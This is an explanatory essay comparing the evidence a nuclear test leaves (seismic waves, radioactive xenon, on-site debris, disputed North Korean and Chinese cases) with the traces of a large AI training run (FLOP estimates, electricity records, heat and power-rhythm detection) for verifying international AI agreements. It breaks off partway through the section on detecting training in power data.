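# What evidence a completed AI training run leaves behind, compared with the radioactive traces of a nuclear test

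## What is left after a nuclear test and after a training run

Governments that monitor nuclear test bans rely partly on evidence that outlasts the explosion. Seismic waves from an underground test reach distant instruments within minutes. Days or weeks later, monitors may also detect radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear fission produces and that can seep out of the rock and drift across a border. One government may likewise want to know about the training of a large AI model that another may want to keep secret. Training usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. What evidence remains afterwards, and whether any of it is comparable to the xenon, matters for proposals to put AI development under international rules.

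The two situations differ from the start. After a suspected test, the neighbouring country has a seismic record with a time and a rough location, and it wants to know whether the shock was nuclear. In 1963 that doubt helped prevent a complete test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and that Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Khrushchev had offered three. The treaty that both sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Monitoring has improved a great deal since then. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of about 300 stations that detect waves and airborne particles, from which analysts infer where a test took place.

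A training run produces no shock for the neighbour to investigate. The neighbour may know of a large data centre, but it could have been used during those months to answer customers' requests or run small experiments. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at three AI companies, including China's MiniMax and Z.ai. So the neighbour has to establish that a run took place before estimating how large it was.

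Several proposed agreements would restrict or monitor training runs according to their size, usually measured as the number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that went into the run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers treaties that would forbid training above a FLOP threshold, or forbid any run without a licence. Baker imagines leading countries requiring an independent auditor's approval before a high-risk run, with the amount of computation as one possible criterion. Daley's test case is a deal in which the United States and China declare runs above a threshold in advance and let each other monitor them.

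Test bans are a natural model for AI agreements. States have monitored compliance with test bans mostly from a distance, and Baker finds no clear case of a violation. But Baker does not expect remote sensors to verify AI agreements, and looks instead to mechanisms built into the chips, which inspectors would have to check on site. Daley adds that detection gives "information, not a warning" if it comes after the developer has trained and copied the model.

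### How a training run works

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for calculating with them. The weights start out as random values. To train the model, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The chips repeat this step until the planned data or the budget runs out, and the developer keeps the final weights. A shorter phase called post-training usually follows, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills.

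Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is no longer near the frontier, but it is a convenient example because Meta published its details. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024), the model has 405 billion weights, and the main phase of training used 15.6 trillion tokens. For most of that phase, each step covered about 16 million tokens, and Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps.

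At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes. That is ten times the memory of one H100, the chip Meta trained it on, so the developer has to split the model across many chips, which exchange results at every step. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can halt the whole job. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and restart from the latest one. The finished model fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that once training is finished, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably.

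A simple rule gives the size of a run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. When a model processes one token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. Working backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token:

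total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another within a passage, which grows with the length of the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, with passages of 8,192 tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula adds only about 4 percent. The short rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports.

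The size of a model file is a poor guide to the computation used to train it, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, engineers enter only the active weights as N. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Llama's total, although the two models have almost the same number of weights.

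Multiplying the hours the chips ran by their speed gives a second estimate of the same total. NVIDIA's copy of Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. (The larger figure on the card, 39.3 million, includes two smaller models.) Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and with all of them running, 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 78 days. A thousand chips would have needed three and a half years, so a developer who wants to finish quickly needs a large facility. In the main configuration, each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41 percent of its theoretical peak, a share engineers call utilisation.

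Chip-hours multiplied by speed give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth more than Meta's figure. Stoppages probably explain part of the gap, since Meta says only that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. The agreement is close for an outsider's estimate, but the estimate depends on numbers that Meta chose to publish. Someone who has only the finished model can count N but has to find out D, and someone who can count only the chips and days at the building has to find out what the chips were doing.

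Frontier runs have since grown. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. But in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. backslashN considers this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because it suggests that the computing power left unmonitored may soon be enough to be dangerous, or may be already.

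### Unavoidable traces, business records and inspection records

A trace is anything that outlasts an event and from which someone can infer the event. The traces of a training run differ in why they exist, and this affects how far an inspector, the party trying to establish what a developer trained, can rely on them. (Technical papers call the developer the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".)

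An unavoidable trace is one that physics or the process itself produces, whatever the operator wants. A nuclear test produces xenon. A training run uses electricity, gives off heat and produces weights, which are the purpose of the run. The operator may still be able to hide an unavoidable trace. For example, the weights are the most complete product of a run, but they can be stored on an encrypted drive in a locked room.

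Developers and their suppliers make business records for their own work. Engineers log chip failures so they can fix them, the power company sends a bill, and developers save checkpoints so that a crash doesn't lose weeks of computation. These records are valuable as evidence largely because they weren't made for an inspector, so the people who made them had little reason to mislead one. For the same reason, nobody has to keep the records or put them in a form an inspector can use.

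An inspection record exists only because a rule or an agreement requires it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons have long declared how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the accounts. Shavit proposes a similar system for AI, in which chips would occasionally record the weights in their memory and developers would keep a history of each training run to explain those records. Inspectors could ask for exactly the information they need, but they would have to make sure that the developer had not tampered with the recording.

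A checkpoint that a developer saves in case of a crash is a business record, but it becomes an inspection record if a treaty requires the developer to keep it for five years. The file may be identical, but the developer now knows that an inspector will read it, so the inspector can no longer assume that the developer produced it honestly.

### What an inspector needs to know about a trace

Shavit assumes that a developer may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer will try to suppress every trace it can. Seven questions help to judge how useful the remaining traces are as evidence.

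1. Does the trace arise without the operator's consent? If it does not, a developer bent on cheating can simply decline to make it.
2. Does it leave the site? Gas can cross a border unaided, but a log on a server stays there until someone hands it over or steals it. Wasil and colleagues divide their ten verification methods along similar lines. A state can use satellite images, customs data or whistleblowers with little or no help from the country it suspects, whereas it needs that country's permission to inspect a data centre.
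3. How long does it last? Radioactive gas decays and thins out, which sets the inspector a deadline. A file lasts as long as someone keeps a copy, which could be an afternoon or decades.
4. Is it specific to the event? A high electricity bill fits many uses of a data centre. Even proof that training took place may not be enough, because, as Shavit notes, a harmful model and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.
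5. Does it date the event? A limit on training applies from a certain day, and a developer caught with a powerful model could say that the run finished before then.
6. Does it point to the actor? The owner of the chips, the customer who rented them and the state that hosts the building may be three different parties. Daley warns that a developer could also spread one run over several firms or countries, so that no single site shows the whole.
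7. Can the operator remove it? Deleting a file takes seconds, while recalling an invoice from a supplier's archive is much harder. Forgery belongs under the same heading, since a false record can replace a true one.

For training runs, the fourth question also covers how large the run was, because the rule would limit a quantity. Suppose an agreement sets the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP and an inspector can estimate a run's size only to within a factor of three. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be consistent with both a lawful run and a violation. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B came within a sixth of the true figure only because Meta had published the speed of its chips and the hours they ran.

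No single trace has to meet all seven criteria, because traces can be combined. In test-ban monitoring, seismic waves give the time and place of an explosion, and radioactive gas, if any escapes, shows that it was nuclear.

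## How xenon and fallout particles record a nuclear explosion

Seismologists can often tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides and sends out strong compressional waves, while in an earthquake masses of rock slip past each other and produce more shear waves, which shake the ground sideways. A chemical explosion pushes outwards just as a nuclear one does, so in 1993 American scientists set off a kiloton of chemical explosive under Rainier Mesa, at the Nevada test site, as a stand-in for a nuclear test. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026, meant to improve the detection of small nuclear ones.

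Fission, unlike a chemical explosion, leaves radioactive atoms behind. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, uses four monitoring techniques. Three record waves in rock, water and air. The CTBTO describes the fourth, measuring radioactive atoms, as the only one that can give clear evidence that an explosion was nuclear (CTBTO, 2013).

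### From the fission to the surface

A uranium or plutonium nucleus splits into two lighter nuclei, in any of hundreds of possible pairs. Most of these fragments are unstable and decay from one element into the next until they reach a stable form. Four forms of xenon produced this way are useful for monitoring: xenon-135, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-131m. The m marks a nucleus that holds extra energy, which it later releases. According to *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, the treaty network monitors these four because an explosion makes a lot of them, they tend to seep through the ground, and they have suitable half-lives. A gas that lasted for decades would build up in the atmosphere and mask new releases.

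Fission produces very little of the xenon directly. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) lists the yields for each step. In plutonium, about 7 fissions in 100 eventually lead to xenon-133, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 produce it directly. The rest forms through the decay of tin, antimony, tellurium and finally iodine-133, which has a half-life of 20.8 hours. Xenon-135 comes mostly from iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours. Xenon-131m comes from iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, and only about 1 percent of iodine-131 decays produce it.

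Iodine and the elements that decay into it react with other substances and condense, so much of this material ends up trapped in the molten rock around the cavity. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything, and it stays a gas as the cavity cools.

Gas can escape quickly or slowly. If the plug or the rock above the bomb fails, the explosion's pressure blows gas out within seconds or minutes. De Geer notes that such leaks were common when the major powers tested often, and that crews also released gas when they drilled back into the cavity for samples. If the rock holds, some gas may still rise through the chimney, the column of rubble that forms when the cavity's roof collapses. Experiments at Pahute Mesa in Nevada, described in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, suggest that gas can reach the surface this way within hours or days, even after a well-contained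 test.

Over the following weeks and months, changes in air pressure move the gas towards the surface. When the pressure falls, gas rises through the cracks, and when it rises, air pushes the gas back down. In between, some of the gas soaks into the rock beside the cracks and isn't pushed all the way back, so each cycle leaves it a little higher. *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test*, published in 2026, describes this barometric pumping as a ratchet that works much faster than diffusion alone. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* recounts how tracer gases released by the explosion in the 1993 experiment gradually crossed 400 metres of rock. In *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion*, Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise at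 an old test tunnel that was considered very well contained. They still detected gas at the surface when air pressure was low, and concluded that it had come through practically invisible cracks.

A test in the open air also scatters dust carrying dozens of fission products, and filters can collect this fallout far away. An underground test normally traps its solid debris, but barium-140 can escape because it starts out as a gas, xenon-140. Xenon-140 has a half-life of 13.6 seconds and decays through caesium into barium-140, a solid that clings to dust and has a half-life of nearly 13 days. If a filter picks up barium-140 without the usual mix of other fission products, gas probably escaped from the ground almost immediately and became solid in the air. De Geer reports that Swedish stations have twice recorded debris with a large excess of barium-140, both times after shallow underground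 tests.

### Catching the gas and tracing the wind

Wind greatly dilutes the gas. De Geer calculated that in May 2010, each becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) released in North Korea would have reached stations in Japan and eastern Russia at a concentration between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁸ becquerels per cubic metre of air. Even a release of 700 billion becquerels would then have arrived at a concentration of at most 0.0007 becquerels per cubic metre.

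To measure xenon in the air, the Swedish-designed SAUNA system, which the treaty network uses at Takasaki in Japan, draws about a cubic metre of air an hour through activated charcoal, which traps the xenon. After 12 hours of collection and 7 of processing, about one cubic centimetre of xenon is left, nearly all of it stable. A detector then spends 11 hours counting decays that emit an electron and a gamma ray together, which helps to exclude stray radiation. The system can detect xenon-133 down to about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or roughly 130 atoms per cubic metre. The detection limit for xenon-135 is more than four times higher, because so much of it decays while the machine is processing the sample.

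To find out where the gas came from, analysts run a weather model backwards. For a given sample, the model calculates how much a release at each place and hour would have contributed to it. Any place with a contribution above zero is a possible source. Analysts can narrow these down to a smaller region, though often still a large one, by adding other samples, including those in which the station found nothing. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, puts the typical error of a calculated path at 20 to 30 percent of the distance travelled, or 200 to 300 kilometres for a station 1,000 kilometres away, and mentions cases in which the true path went in the opposite direction. Seismic waves locate an explosion far more precisely, so in practice analysts check whether the seismic location falls inside the region calculated with the weather model.

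### Dating the fission

The four forms of xenon decay at different rates, so the mixture changes with age. The half-lives give the following for xenon that is not replenished.

| Form | Half-life | Left after 10 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | about 1 part in 80 million | none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 4% | about 3 parts in 100 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 27% | 0.07% |
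| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 56% | 4% |

The gas that reached Takasaki in 2013 was 55 days old. After that long, a station can detect at most two of the xenon forms, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Xenon-133 has gone through 10.5 half-lives and xenon-131m through 4.6, so the ratio of the first to the second has fallen by a factor of nearly 60. Because the ratio halves every 9.4 days, an analyst who knew the starting ratio and measured the current one to within 10 percent could date the explosion to within a day or so.

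The analyst doesn't know the starting ratio, because iodine keeps decaying into xenon after the explosion. With De Geer's half-lives, nearly 10 percent of all the xenon-131m the explosion will ever produce is present on day 55, instead of the 4 percent in the table. The amount of xenon-133 changes much less, because its iodine parent is gone within days. An analyst who ignored the iodine would date the explosion about ten days too early.

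The opposite error occurs if the xenon separates from the iodine early. If they separate after one day, no more xenon-131m is added to the gas, and by day 55 the ratio is about 14 times as high as it would be if they had stayed together. An analyst who assumed they had would estimate that the explosion was about 25 days old. The time of separation depends on how the cavity cooled and when the gas escaped, which outsiders rarely know. An unknown release date also makes the source harder to find, because the winds change from day to day and the modeller has to try one date after another.

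This is why CTBTO said in 2013 only that the ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days before the detection. The seismic record gave the exact day, and the xenon confirmed that fission had occurred at about that time.

### North Korea's announced tests

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests since 2006, and the xenon evidence has differed from test to test. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a yield of only about 0.9 kilotons, and some outsiders at first doubted that it was nuclear. Xenon measurements confirmed that it was. Instruments at Kansong in South Korea found between 1.5 and 7.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, and more distant stations also detected it.

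North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, was about five times as powerful as its first, in 2006, but no station found any xenon. De Geer thinks this should have surprised people less than it did. Seismologists put the 2006 explosion about 200 metres down and the 2009 one about 550 metres down, and North Korea had learned from the first leak. Experts still agreed that the second test was nuclear, but they inferred this from its size and the fact that the first had been nuclear. The inference would have been weaker for a country with no earlier test.

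On 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, and governments had the first data within little more than an hour. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* describes three weeks of checks at stations in and around Japan that found nothing significant. The station at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m 55 days after the explosion. Ussuriysk, in Russia, recorded lower levels a few days later.

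*Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* concludes that the gas left the mountain about seven weeks after the test, in more than one release. Each release contained about 7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-131m, or 1 to 10 percent of the xenon from a 10-kiloton explosion. According to CTBTO, the gas may have leaked out on its own, or workers may have released it when they opened the tunnel.

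The estimate also shows why xenon is a poor guide to the size of a bomb. An explosion of between 0.1 and 1 kiloton could have produced the same quantity of gas if all its xenon had escaped, and only the seismic waves ruled that out. The analysts also couldn't tell from the ratios whether North Korea had used uranium or plutonium.

A similar delay followed the fourth test, on 6 January 2016. The seismic waves left no doubt that there had been a man-made explosion, but xenon did not appear in Japan until seven weeks later. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017) showed that a late release from the test site could explain the xenon, but did not rule out other sources. North Korea tested again in September 2016 and September 2017. Ten days after the 2017 test, the last and largest, South Korea's Nuclear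 Safety and Security Commission announced that it had found traces of xenon-133 and attributed them to the test. The commission could not say whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed.

North Korea announced all six tests and seismometers recorded them, so analysts knew when and where to look. In 2010, analysts faced the harder question of whether radioactive traces could reveal a test that nobody had announced and seismometers had not detected.

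### The disputed explosion of May 2010

On 13 May 2010, a South Korean station at Geojin, just south of the border, measured 2.45 millibecquerels of xenon-133 and 10 millibecquerels of xenon-135 per cubic metre of air. The xenon-135 reading was strange because the isotope loses half its activity every nine hours and is almost gone after a week. Two days later, a filter station on Okinawa began a week of detecting barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140, neither of which it had recorded before. None of the experts who met in Vienna that August could explain the data, De Geer recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*.

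De Geer, who worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, concluded that North Korea had carried out a very small test. A running reactor builds up xenon-133, so its ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 stays between about 0.3 and 0.5. At Geojin the ratio was 4, and a few days earlier it must have been some hundred times higher. The barium implied that gas had reached the air within moments of the fission. But the filters held no iodine or tellurium, which a leaking reactor would normally have released too, so something had trapped everything except the noble gases, as a few hundred metres of rock would.

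The barium-140 also dated the fission, because it decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate. From the ratio of the two, De Geer calculated that the fission took place at about 06:00 universal time on 11 May, give or take a day or so. Lanthanum emits some of its gamma rays two at a time, and a detector can record a pair as a single ray of higher energy. Without a correction for this, the earliest possible date would have moved by three and a half days.

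But no seismic station had reported an explosion. De Geer estimated that a blast of up to 50 tons could have escaped notice abroad, or 200 tons in a large enough cavity. In reply, the seismologists Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) calculated how large an event at the test site could have been without showing up in the records. This limit is lower than the size at which several stations would detect and locate an event. According to State of the Planet (2012), Columbia University's environmental news site, they found that no explosion near the proposed size could have occurred. Richards also warned that a false alarm "could start a war".

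Parts of De Geer's account were open to challenge. Geojin should also have detected xenon-133m, and De Geer explained its absence by proposing an earlier explosion in the same cavity, in April, whose leftover xenon-133 had swamped the mixture. The account therefore required two unseen tests instead of one. Wright, who checked the case independently, rejected xenon readings from Takasaki that De Geer had used. Some were at the station's normal level, and one showed xenon-135 with no detectable xenon-133 five days after the Geojin detection, which no single explosion could produce. Even without those readings, Wright found that winds from the North Korean test site matched the detections at Geojin and Okinawa in both place and time. Later modelling also removed the need to assume an April explosion.

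In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis considered a secret test plausible but rejected De Geer's argument, mainly because of how De Geer had arrived at it. De Geer replied, also in 38 North (2015), that the critics had misunderstood the radionuclide evidence.

In the same year a Chinese-American team searched records from a station about 100 kilometres from the test site and found a tiny event at the site, nine minutes after midnight universal time on 12 May 2010. De Geer had by then moved the estimated fission time about 11 hours later, so the event fell within the range consistent with the barium. The team interpreted the event as an explosion of about three tons. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues (2017) found the same event on other instruments and thought it looked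 more like an earthquake, but did not claim to have proved it. The barium is difficult to explain without a sudden burst of fission, and Wright's wind calculations favour North Korea as its source. Many experts still doubt that a nuclear test took place, because they expect one to leave a recognisable explosion signal in the seismic record.

### Xenon from reactors and medicine

Civilian industry releases the same four forms of xenon. Hospitals use technetium-99m for scans, and producers usually obtain its parent, molybdenum-99, by splitting uranium, which also releases xenon. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon*, identify this production as the largest source of these forms of xenon in the world's air, though research reactors and power stations also contribute. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of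 Radioxenon Plumes* reports that a North American or European power reactor releases between 10⁷ and 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-133 a day, while an isotope plant has in some cases released as much as 10¹⁵ within hours.

A high xenon reading is therefore weak evidence of a nuclear test by itself. In Wright's compilation of measurements made before 2010, the highest xenon-133 reading from Guangzhou in southern China was 17 millibecquerels per cubic metre, more than twice the highest at Kansong after the 2006 test. The ratios between the forms of xenon are more informative than the amounts. Just after an underground explosion, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 can be 10,000 times that of a reactor release, but this difference disappears within days, along with the xenon-135. In 2013 the analysts had only the two longest-lived forms, and CTBTO expert Mika Nikkinen acknowledged that a reactor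 could have produced them under certain conditions. The evidence for a test was the unusual combination of the two forms, the wind, and a known explosion at the right time.

A state that wants to hide a test can seal the tunnel well. Every week that the xenon stays underground, it decays further and becomes harder to distinguish from industrial emissions. The state has no control over the gas once it escapes into the air.

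### What inspectors could find on the spot

Much more evidence remains at the test site itself. Distant stations found nothing after the 2009 test, but De Geer estimates that gas at the surface of the site could have contained several thousand becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre two weeks later. That is more than ten million times the detection limit of a SAUNA station. After four months, the gas could still have contained a few millibecquerels per cubic metre.

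The test-ban treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve a request. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, for 60 days at first and 130 at most. They would look for disturbed ground, record aftershocks, survey the area for radiation and draw gas out of the soil. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* recommends starting as soon as possible and sampling while air pressure is falling. An older idea is to check the samples by monitoring radon while pumping. Soil gas contains much more natural radon than outside air, so a sudden drop in radon means the pump is drawing in air from above, which may carry xenon from a reactor or an isotope plant.

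Inspectors would also look for argon-37, another noble gas, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so about 9 percent remains after four months, compared with less than a thousandth of the xenon-131m. Cosmic rays also produce a little argon-37 in ordinary soil, and inspectors have to allow for that.

The solid debris lasts far longer. The melted rock at the bottom of the cavity holds caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, and any uranium or plutonium the bomb did not consume. In a very small test, more than 99 percent of the uranium or plutonium remains. Inspectors would usually have to drill to reach this material, but water sometimes carries part of it out. The Soviet Union carried out 209 underground explosions in the tunnels at Degelen, in Kazakhstan, the last in 1989. *The Effect of Radionuclide and Chemical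 Contamination on Morphological and Anatomical Parameters* reports that contaminated water still seeps through the cracked rock and comes out near the tunnel mouths.

### The allegation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior official in the US State Department, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, says this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

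The public evidence is one faint tremor. An American official said that it had a magnitude of 2.75 and came from China's test site at Lop Nur, about 450 miles from the station in Kazakhstan that recorded it (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that morning, 12 seconds apart. It could not establish their cause from these data because they were far smaller than the nuclear explosions it can reliably identify, which are those of about 500 tonnes and above. The coordinates it gave are well over 100 kilometres from the test site (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim of a nuclear test. It estimated a yield of between 3 and 15 tonnes if the event was an explosion. The compressional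 waves were strong, as they would be in an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them.

Washington attributes the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. According to a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites, decoupling could make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller than it was. In salt, the largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70. Applying the hard-rock figures to NORSAR's estimate gives a true yield of between 60 and 600 tonnes. The seismic data are therefore compatible with both the allegation and an ordinary small earthquake.

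Xenon could have settled the question, but nobody has announced detecting any. That is only weak evidence in China's favour, because a small explosion makes little gas and a careful operator would have sealed it in. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images from March and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area, but they note that the site is large and that a test might leave nothing visible. Osugi finds it unclear from the published evidence why the United States is so confident, though it may have secret evidence.

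Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that by September 2026 the two governments were holding confidential talks about the suspected tests. An inspection could still help if China allowed one, but the treaty cannot compel it because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have yet to ratify. When the allegation became public, more than five and a half years after the event, xenon-131m from June 2020 would have gone through over 170 half-lives and argon-37 through nearly 60, so inspectors would have to find the right tunnel and drill for the debris.

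## Electricity, heat and satellite images after the run has ended

A training run unavoidably uses electricity and gives off heat, just as a nuclear test unavoidably produces xenon. Instruments can still collect xenon weeks after a test, but a training run's electricity use ends when the chips stop, and its heat soon disperses into the surroundings. After that, an inspector has to rely on measurements made during the run.

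### What a data centre gives off during a run

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have drawn about 11.5 megawatts, and the run's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. These figures cover only the chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts alone, and about 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network. At the same ratio, Meta's run would have needed about 25 megawatts and 46 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling.

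Power demand fluctuates during training because the chips draw less power while they exchange results in each step. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths these swings, estimates that an H100's power draw falls by 80 percent within milliseconds, and gives the example of a load that falls from 35 megawatts to 7. Other estimates are nearer 30 percent. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations at about that frequency.

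When a run ends and no other work is waiting, electricity demand drops sharply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a site's power can fall within seconds towards an idle level of 20 to 25 percent. If other jobs are queued, the chips start on those, and there may be no lasting drop.

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which chillers or cooling towers pass to the outside air. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, which absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours per litre, so removing the heat of Meta's chips by evaporation alone would have taken some 32,000 cubic metres of water. Once the chips stop, the roof and the cooling equipment return to normal temperatures within hours. The wind mixes the vapour with the moisture already in the air, and nothing in the vapour identifies it as coming from a data centre, so an inspector who arrives a week later can't sample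 it. A site with its own gas turbines also emits carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere far longer than xenon, but the exhaust is the same whether the turbines power a training run or a town.

### From a meter reading to a number of FLOP

Power companies meter their customers' electricity use for billing. A large customer's meter usually stores one figure every 15 minutes to an hour, and companies commonly keep billing data for years in case of a dispute. The developer cannot delete these records because the power company holds them. They cover a whole site or supply line and show precisely when the electricity was used. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain such grid data by espionage if the other state refused to share it.

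They also propose converting the energy that reached a site into an approximate number of FLOP. The most that the chips could have done is

maximum FLOP = E × s ÷ p,

where E is the energy the chips used, s is a chip's peak speed and p is its power at that speed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which at 700 watts makes 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. The 21.6 gigawatt-hours equal 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, so the limit is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly three times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported, mainly because of Meta's 41 percent utilisation.

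The real meter covers the whole site, which widens the gap between the inspector's limit and the true figure. Suppose it recorded 50 gigawatt-hours, including cooling. An inspector who did not know how much went to fans, network switches and other equipment would have to assume the chips could have used all of it. The limit would then rise to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost seven times the true figure. If the chips could have used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, the limit would double again. The true maximum could be higher still, because a chip running below its rated power can often do more calculations per joule. The inspector therefore also needs to know which chips were in the building and how efficiently anyone could have run them.

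Even a loose upper limit based on electricity use can rule out a large training run at a site. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, H100 chips alone use about 20 gigawatt-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 10 in 8-bit. A site with those chips that used only 2 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have hosted the whole run that year, though it could have contributed to one spread across several sites.

A high reading proves much less. Data centres commonly run many jobs at once, and *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a changing set of jobs, each occupying part of the building for hours to days. Four runs of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would have used about as much energy as the single Llama run, but all four would be lawful under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Llama run would exceed. The energy could also have gone into answering users' requests. Processing a token for a user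 takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so the arithmetic in the Llama run would have been enough to process 47 trillion tokens for users.

Weeks of flat electricity demand are weak evidence of training. Chatbot use tends to rise and fall with the working day, while *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that training looks like a steady industrial load at hourly resolution. But an operator can also keep demand flat by running other work in the quiet hours, and a bitcoin mine draws power just as steadily.

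### Detecting the rhythm of training

The roughly one-second cycle is more specific evidence of training than the energy total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding it. The software cuts a power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for one strong frequency that changes only slowly from piece to piece. It has to allow for this change because slow chips, heat and congested connections alter the pace of a run. In the paper's model, answering users produces no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests changes at every step. With five minutes of simulated readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

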